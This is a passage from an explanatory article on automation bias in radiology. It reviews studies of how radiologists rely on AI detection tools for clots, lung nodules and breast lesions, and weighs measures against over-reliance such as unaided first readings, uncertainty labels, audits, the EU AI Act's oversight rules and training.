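Junior residents changed their answer because of the AI in 30.6% of clot readings, compared with 7.6% for the seniors, and wrong output misled them slightly more often. Much of this extra reliance is reasonable, since the juniors missed more clots and so had more to correct. In one case, the AI missed a clot in a small artery of the right lower lobe, and one junior resident then missed it too. In another, it marked an image artefact as a clot, and one junior resident accepted the mark. None of the six accepted a false mark on a lymph node, perhaps because a lymph node is easy to recognise once someone looks at it.

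Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no such pattern with experience, but the radiologists in their data signed final reports and had generally finished their training. Together, the two studies suggest that the difference between a first-year resident and a specialist matters more than the difference between 10 and 20 years of practice, though this is a guess based on only six residents, four of them junior.

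### Better detection, and findings nobody counted

In an early hospital study of radiologists at the University of Alabama, Rothenberg and colleagues compared 503 CTPA scans read without AI to 1,023 read with it. The average wait for positive scans fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes. Accuracy did not improve significantly (97.6% without AI and 98.6% with it), according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*. Radiologists missed 12.3% of emboli without AI and 6.1% with it, but there were so few emboli that this difference could also be due to chance.

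*Prospective Clinical Evaluation of the Miss Rate of Unassisted and AI-Assisted Radiologists*, an earlier report of the same project by Rothenberg, Abozeed and colleagues, gave much lower percentages. In that study, as at Northwell, a chest radiologist checked only the scans on which the radiology report and the AI disagreed. Radiologists appeared to have missed 3 emboli in the phase without AI, compared with 64 positive scans in that phase, and only 1 in the phase with AI. A broader check of the scans may be one reason the later figures are higher.

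The benefit is clearer for incidental emboli, which turn up on scans ordered for another reason. Savage and colleagues found in 2024 that radiologists' sensitivity for these rose from 80% to 96% with AI. Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues tested software that moved cancer patients' routine chest CTs up the queue if it detected an unexpected embolism, and reported a shorter time to diagnosis. A flag probably helps most here because a radiologist measuring a tumour isn't looking for clots and may not open the scan for days.

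The reverse problem, missing other findings on unflagged scans, has had much less attention. About nine in ten CTPA scans show no embolism, but something else has usually made the patient breathless, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. The CTPA studies described here scored whether radiologists found clots, so they can't show whether radiologists missed more of these other findings.

Reading times give only a hint of how much radiologists rely on AI. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, residents spent 33 seconds on scans without an embolism when they used AI and 43 seconds when they didn't. They were looking only for clots, so reading faster may have done no harm. In the hospital study by Batra's team, radiologists wrote full reports, and Medical Xpress reports that their reading time averaged 26.5 minutes before the tool was introduced and 26.3 minutes after. That is reassuring,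 but the averages cover only scans with a clot and leave out patients whose breathlessness had another cause, such as pneumonia.

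## Ways to reduce over-reliance and the evidence for them

To limit automation bias, a department can change when radiologists see the AI output, how they search the scan, what the software displays, or how the department checks for misses afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these measures on chest CT, but mainly for nodules, so the evidence on findings like Ruth's consolidation is indirect.

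### Reading the scan before the marks appear

In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan unaided before seeing the software's marks, so the marks can't distract from the first search and an empty result can't cut it short. Beyer, Zierott and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection*, compared second-reader with concurrent use, at a time when nodule detectors were much cruder than they are now. Four radiologists read 50 chest CTs twice with a Siemens prototype. In the first session, the marks were visible from the start. In the second, a median of 14 weeks later, they appeared only after an unaided reading. In a newer study, one of seven reviewed by Singh and colleagues, six readers searched 150 chest CTs for nodules of up to 10 mm.

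| Study and measure | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, sensitivity (nodules above 4 mm) | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Beyer and colleagues, time per scan | 294 s | 274 s | 337 s |
| Six-reader study, sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Six-reader study, time per scan | 156 s | 124 s | 197 s |

In the older study, adding the software after an unaided reading raised sensitivity by 7 points, so it clearly marked some nodules that the radiologists had missed. Marks from the same prototype produced no gain when they were visible from the start. The radiologists may have searched less and missed about as many extra unmarked nodules as the marks helped them find, or they may have rejected more of the correct marks. Practice may also explain the lack of gain, because the unaided and second-reader figures both come from the later session.

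In the newer study, the 2-point difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant. Two other chest CT studies disagree with each other. Researchers in Verona found that using CAD as a second reader was more sensitive but slower (AuntMinnie, *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*), while a team in Kobe found no significant benefit from reading unaided first (AuntMinnie, *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read*).

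Second-reader use took 63 seconds longer per scan than concurrent use in the older study and 73 seconds longer in the newer one, which adds about an hour a day for a radiologist who reads 50 chest CTs daily. It is less certain whether concurrent use saves time compared with reading without AI. Singh and colleagues pooled two studies and found an average saving of 11 seconds, but the confidence interval ran from eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower. In a randomised trial of 911 people having low-dose chest CT, radiologists averaged 187 seconds per scan with AI and 172 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to ReachMD.

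These nodule studies don't show whether reading the scan before seeing the AI output protects against errors in that output. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI output from the start, and eight had to record provisional answers before seeing it. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and added a red triangle if the level reached 60%.

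A finding with a confidence level of 59% should look about as suspicious as one at 60%, so any sudden jump in reporting at the cut-off is probably due to the triangle. The triangle raised the chance of reporting a finding by about 24 percentage points among vets who saw the output from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered first.

The vets who answered first were less influenced by the AI whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts usually agree on, they were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96%. They changed only 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted. Since the AI was more accurate than the vets overall, they would have been more accurate if they had changed more of them.

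Radiologists changed their answers much more readily in a mammography experiment. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI-suggested BI-RADS categories, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and revised their answer towards it in 33.9% when they had already given their own. The first figure probably includes some ratings they would have got wrong without AI, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the second shows that recording an answer doesn't stop radiologists from abandoning it. Moving one step along a scale may feel like a smaller concession than adding or deleting a finding.

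*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar problem in radiography. Participants made a diagnosis before seeing AI feedback, but their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points when the feedback was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. Reading the scan before seeing the AI output therefore seems better at preventing omission errors, which depend on how the reader searches the scan, than commission errors, which can happen at any time after the AI's marks appear.

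### Why the first reading has to be a full one

Second-reader use guarantees only that the software's marks are hidden at first. A radiologist who knows they are coming may skim the scan and wait for the software to point out the nodules.

In the earlier example of 100 nodules, the AI marks 80, and the radiologist working alone finds 75% of both the marked and the unmarked ones. In a full first reading, the radiologist finds 15 of the 20 unmarked nodules and can then reach a total of 95 by accepting every correct mark. If the radiologist skims and the detection rate falls to 40%, they find only 8 of the 20, but the total is still 88. A department that looked only at the total would see an improvement over the 75 nodules found without AI.

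The nodule marks don't show consolidation that the radiologist missed. If skimming lowers the radiologist's chance of noticing Ruth's consolidation from 90% to 60%, that chance stays at about 60% unless the radiologist searches the lungs again after the marks appear.

Fogliato and colleagues compared vets who had to answer before seeing the AI output and then reconsider with vets who did not have to answer first. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, even though the first group had an extra step. The researchers suggest that the second group may have spent more time considering the AI output. But the times would also be similar if the first group hurried its initial reading.

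A viewing program could keep the marks hidden until the radiologist has scrolled through the whole stack and entered a provisional list of findings. This would at least prevent radiologists from skipping the first reading, and the list would show which findings they added or dropped after seeing the AI output. Completing these steps wouldn't prove that they had searched the lungs, since the radiologists in the study by Rubin and colleagues looked near only about a quarter of the lung. Mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI output about as often as one who hadn't used AI, according to AJMC (2026).

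Some researchers have let the AI read first and had a radiologist check its reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked mammogram readings made by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This suggests healthy scepticism, but after adjustment for a normal screening population, the AI-first arrangement would still lead to more recalls (20.8% of women instead of 16.8%).

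### Systematic search and checklists

A fixed search order, such as airways, lungs, heart, vessels and then bones, is meant to prevent search errors. A radiologist who follows it will look at the base of the left lung whether or not the AI has drawn a box elsewhere. A checklist adds a reminder for each step.

In 2006, the Iowa researchers tested whether a checklist could reduce satisfaction of search on chest X-rays, but it did not solve the problem. A reader can tick "lungs" from memory without looking again. A checklist also does little for a reader who has looked at a consolidation but dismissed it or not recognised it.

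A list of specific diseases might work better than a list of body parts. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, far fewer radiologists missed the breast mass when it was on a list of possible findings. But such a list can't name every disease, and it may encourage false alarms.

After a nodule tool displays its marks, a short prompt such as "Consolidation? Clots? Fluid? Bones?" might be enough to make radiologists search the scan again. It would add a few seconds per scan, but without a test on chest CT, nobody knows whether they would search again or just click through the prompt.

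### Showing doubt and the limits of the search

Software could show how reliable its result is, instead of just showing a mark or no mark. In December 2026, researchers presented a system for mammograms that gives each case one of three labels. "Rule-in" means that a positive AI result is reliable, "rule-out" means that a negative one is, and "uncertain" means that radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

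Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports an average sensitivity of 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three labels, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. The share of negative readings that were correct also rose, from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the labels. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve didn't change significantly, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from a lower decision threshold. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the results need confirmation in larger studies.

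Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists reading chest X-rays became less accurate when the algorithm gave an intermediate probability. The "uncertain" label could help with this, because advice to ignore the software might be easier to use than a figure of 35%. But the label won't help when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Hall's figures don't show how often readers accepted a false "rule-out", which would be the best test of whether the labels reduce automation bias.

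On chest CT, a nodule tool would also have to show its uncertainty about places it hasn't marked, perhaps with faint outlines around candidates that fell just below the cut-off. These outlines would give the radiologist more marks to check, and in the Nottingham mammography study, reading times were longer for cases with more marks.

Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced an AI's output, have given mixed results. In the Milan experiment, they roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. However, the heatmap session was always the last of three, so practice may have contributed. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers created them by changing the AI's suggested category, and if the heatmaps still reflected its original output,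 they would sometimes have contradicted the changed suggestion, giving radiologists a clue that a real AI error would not.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned radiologists to read mammograms with AI suggestions alone, with suggestions and a heatmap, or with suggestions, a heatmap and details such as the lesion's shape. The explanations had little effect on how much incorrect suggestions influenced the radiologists. Because assignment was random, practice can't explain differences between the groups, but the heatmaps were imitations drawn by a senior radiologist.

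A nodule tool could also display what it doesn't check for. Instead of "no nodules detected", the screen might read "Nodule search only: not checked for pneumonia, clots or fractures". This would take almost no effort to add and would address the mistake of taking "no nodules" to mean "normal". No published experiment seems to have tested such a message on chest CT, and radiologists might soon stop noticing it if it appears on every scan. The format could matter too. Brady and colleagues cite a study of lung nodule detection in which many radiologists preferred marks drawn on the image, but only a plain text result improved their performance.

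### Software that responds to the radiologist's own reading

CoRaX, a research system for chest X-rays, makes no suggestions until the radiologist has produced a report. A sensor records where the radiologist looks. The system compares the gaze data and the report with its own analysis of the image, and if the radiologist seems to have missed something, it suggests a region to look at again and names the possible abnormality. It is designed to catch misses without showing the radiologist marks on every image.

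The developers tested CoRaX on existing eye-tracking data with simulated misses of five abnormalities, including lung opacity and fluid around the lung. It corrected about 21% of random misses and nearly 35% when the developers focused on harder cases, according to RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography*.

RSNA also reports that the system left 22 abnormalities uncorrected in the random set and 31 in the harder set. If these counts cover all the remaining misses, the system corrected only about 6 misses in the random set and 16 or 17 in the harder set. It also made 9 and 10 false referrals, respectively, so in the random set radiologists would have had to dismiss more false referrals than they gained in corrections.

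No radiologist has yet used CoRaX in a live clinical test. Radiologists who expect it to catch anything important might search less carefully, even though it failed to correct most of the simulated misses. Its developers hope to extend it to three-dimensional images. On chest CT, it would have to record which slice was on screen as well as where the radiologist was looking.

### Broader tools and drafted reports

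If a nodule-only tool makes radiologists miss consolidation, an obvious remedy is to use a tool that also marks consolidation, clots and broken ribs. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes a study in which a chest CT tool led to additional actionable findings in 5 of 40 scans without increasing reading time.

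In a more recent study of chest X-rays, four commercial tools saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per image but did not improve accuracy, and false positives increased, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*.

A broader tool can also make a missing mark more persuasive. When a tool that searches for consolidation marks nothing, that is real evidence against consolidation, whereas an empty result from a nodule tool is not. Suppose that the broader tool marks 85 of 100 consolidations, and that a radiologist working alone finds 90. With the tool, the radiologist reports 83 of the 85 marked ones. Of the other 15, the radiologist would have found 13 or 14 alone but now finds only 7, because the missing mark is reassuring. The total is still 90, but some patients whose consolidation the radiologist would have found without the tool now go untreated.

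Software that drafts the whole report could make over-reliance worse, because a draft may state that "the lungs are clear" when there is a consolidation. The radiologist must then find the consolidation and also notice and delete the false sentence. A draft can also leave out a finding, and a fluent report gives no sign that anything is missing.

The evidence on AI drafting comes mostly from X-rays. In 2025, Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine compared about 12,000 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote using AI drafts with the same number written without them. Drafts cut the average time per report by about 15%, and reviewers who checked 800 of the reports found no difference in clinical accuracy. This is good evidence that drafting needn't make reports worse overall. But radiologists could have missed more of the findings that the drafts left out, and gains elsewhere could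 hide that loss, as in the nodule studies.

In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without AI help. If the AI drafts had omitted a real finding on five of the X-rays, there would have been only 15 assisted readings in which to check whether the radiologists added it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how often radiologists add findings that a chest CT draft omits with how often they report the same findings unaided. Until one does, it is safest to assume that tools covering more findings shift the problem to the findings they still omit.

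### Checking scans that nobody questioned

After introducing a tool, a hospital can compare its output with the radiologists' reports. Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every AI tool at least once a year and tracking scans that the software failed to process. Northwell's experts corrected reports where necessary. According to Carey, the AI was right in 23% of its disagreements with radiologists in the early analysis of Northwell's scans.

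To find what both the radiologist and the AI missed, the hospital has to reread a random sample of scans that both called negative. The chance of finding at least one miss in the sample is:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the share of these scans with a missed finding, and n is the number of scans in the sample. If 2 in every 1,000 contain a miss, the results are:

| Scans reread | Misses expected | Chance of finding at least one |
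|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 500 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 95% |

An audit of 100 scans would probably find no misses, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that it had no problem. Rereading 1,500 scans at five minutes each would take 125 hours, and finding no misses among them would show only that the miss rate is probably below about 2 in 1,000.

The people who reread the scans should not see the AI output or the original report, and they should look for every important kind of finding, not just nodules. Mixing in some scans with known abnormalities would keep them from assuming that every scan is normal.

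A missed finding in the sample doesn't show that the AI caused the miss. To test that, the hospital could hide the AI output on a random selection of scans and compare the miss rates. That would take far more work, because detecting an increase from 2 to 4 misses per 1,000 with 80% power requires nearly 12,000 rereads in each group. A hospital could reduce the number by having a second algorithm pick out suspicious scans, as in the study of missed breast lesions, but it would then overlook whatever both algorithms miss.

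Singh and colleagues suggest that reading some scans without AI may also help radiologists keep their skills. The study of three radiologists who stopped using nodule software raised concerns about skill loss too.

Hospitals should test the software's performance separately from that of the people using it. An update can make a familiar tool less accurate without anyone noticing at first. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser recommends regularly testing AI systems on a separate set of local cases.

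### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation
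- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- "correctly interpret" the output
- decide "not to use" the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't yet apply to chest CT software. The Act originally set them to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028.

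US regulations limit what triage software may do. It may not point to a place in the original image or remove scans from the queue, and it must operate "in parallel with the standard of care, which remains the default option". Its label must also describe situations in which it may fail. Under these rules, an unflagged CTPA still needs a full reading, but the rules can't ensure that it gets one. They also can't ensure that the software is used mainly to sort the queue, and in the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, it was not.

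### Whether warnings and training work

Article 14 is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias will be better able to resist it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a similar idea in a second mammography experiment. One group of radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of AI, one watched a video about its strengths, one watched a video about both, and a fourth watched no video. The radiologists then rated 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, 27% of which were wrong. The videos made little difference to how far the suggestions influenced them.

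The two experiments had 92 radiologists in seven groups, or about 13 per group, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. But there is other evidence that warnings are weak. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A radiologist given only a general warning doesn't know which result to doubt and can only check everything more carefully, which is hard to keep up through a long shift.

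Practice with wrong AI output might reduce over-reliance. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) recommends that trainees interpret images before seeing the AI's assessment and discuss cases where the algorithm failed. This is an opinion, not the result of a trial. A 2008 experiment outside medicine by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey provides some support. Engineering students ran a simulated industrial system with an automated aid, and those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough.

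Such training could also teach radiologists to ignore correct marks if it shows them too many AI mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists already gave an accurate algorithm too little weight. A training set for a nodule tool should therefore contain mistakes at roughly the same rate as the real product, alongside many correct marks. It should also include scans like Ruth's, where the tool is right about the nodule but the patient also has pneumonia. To find out whether the training works, researchers would have to test whether radiologists find more unmarked abnormalities some months later without rejecting more correct marks.
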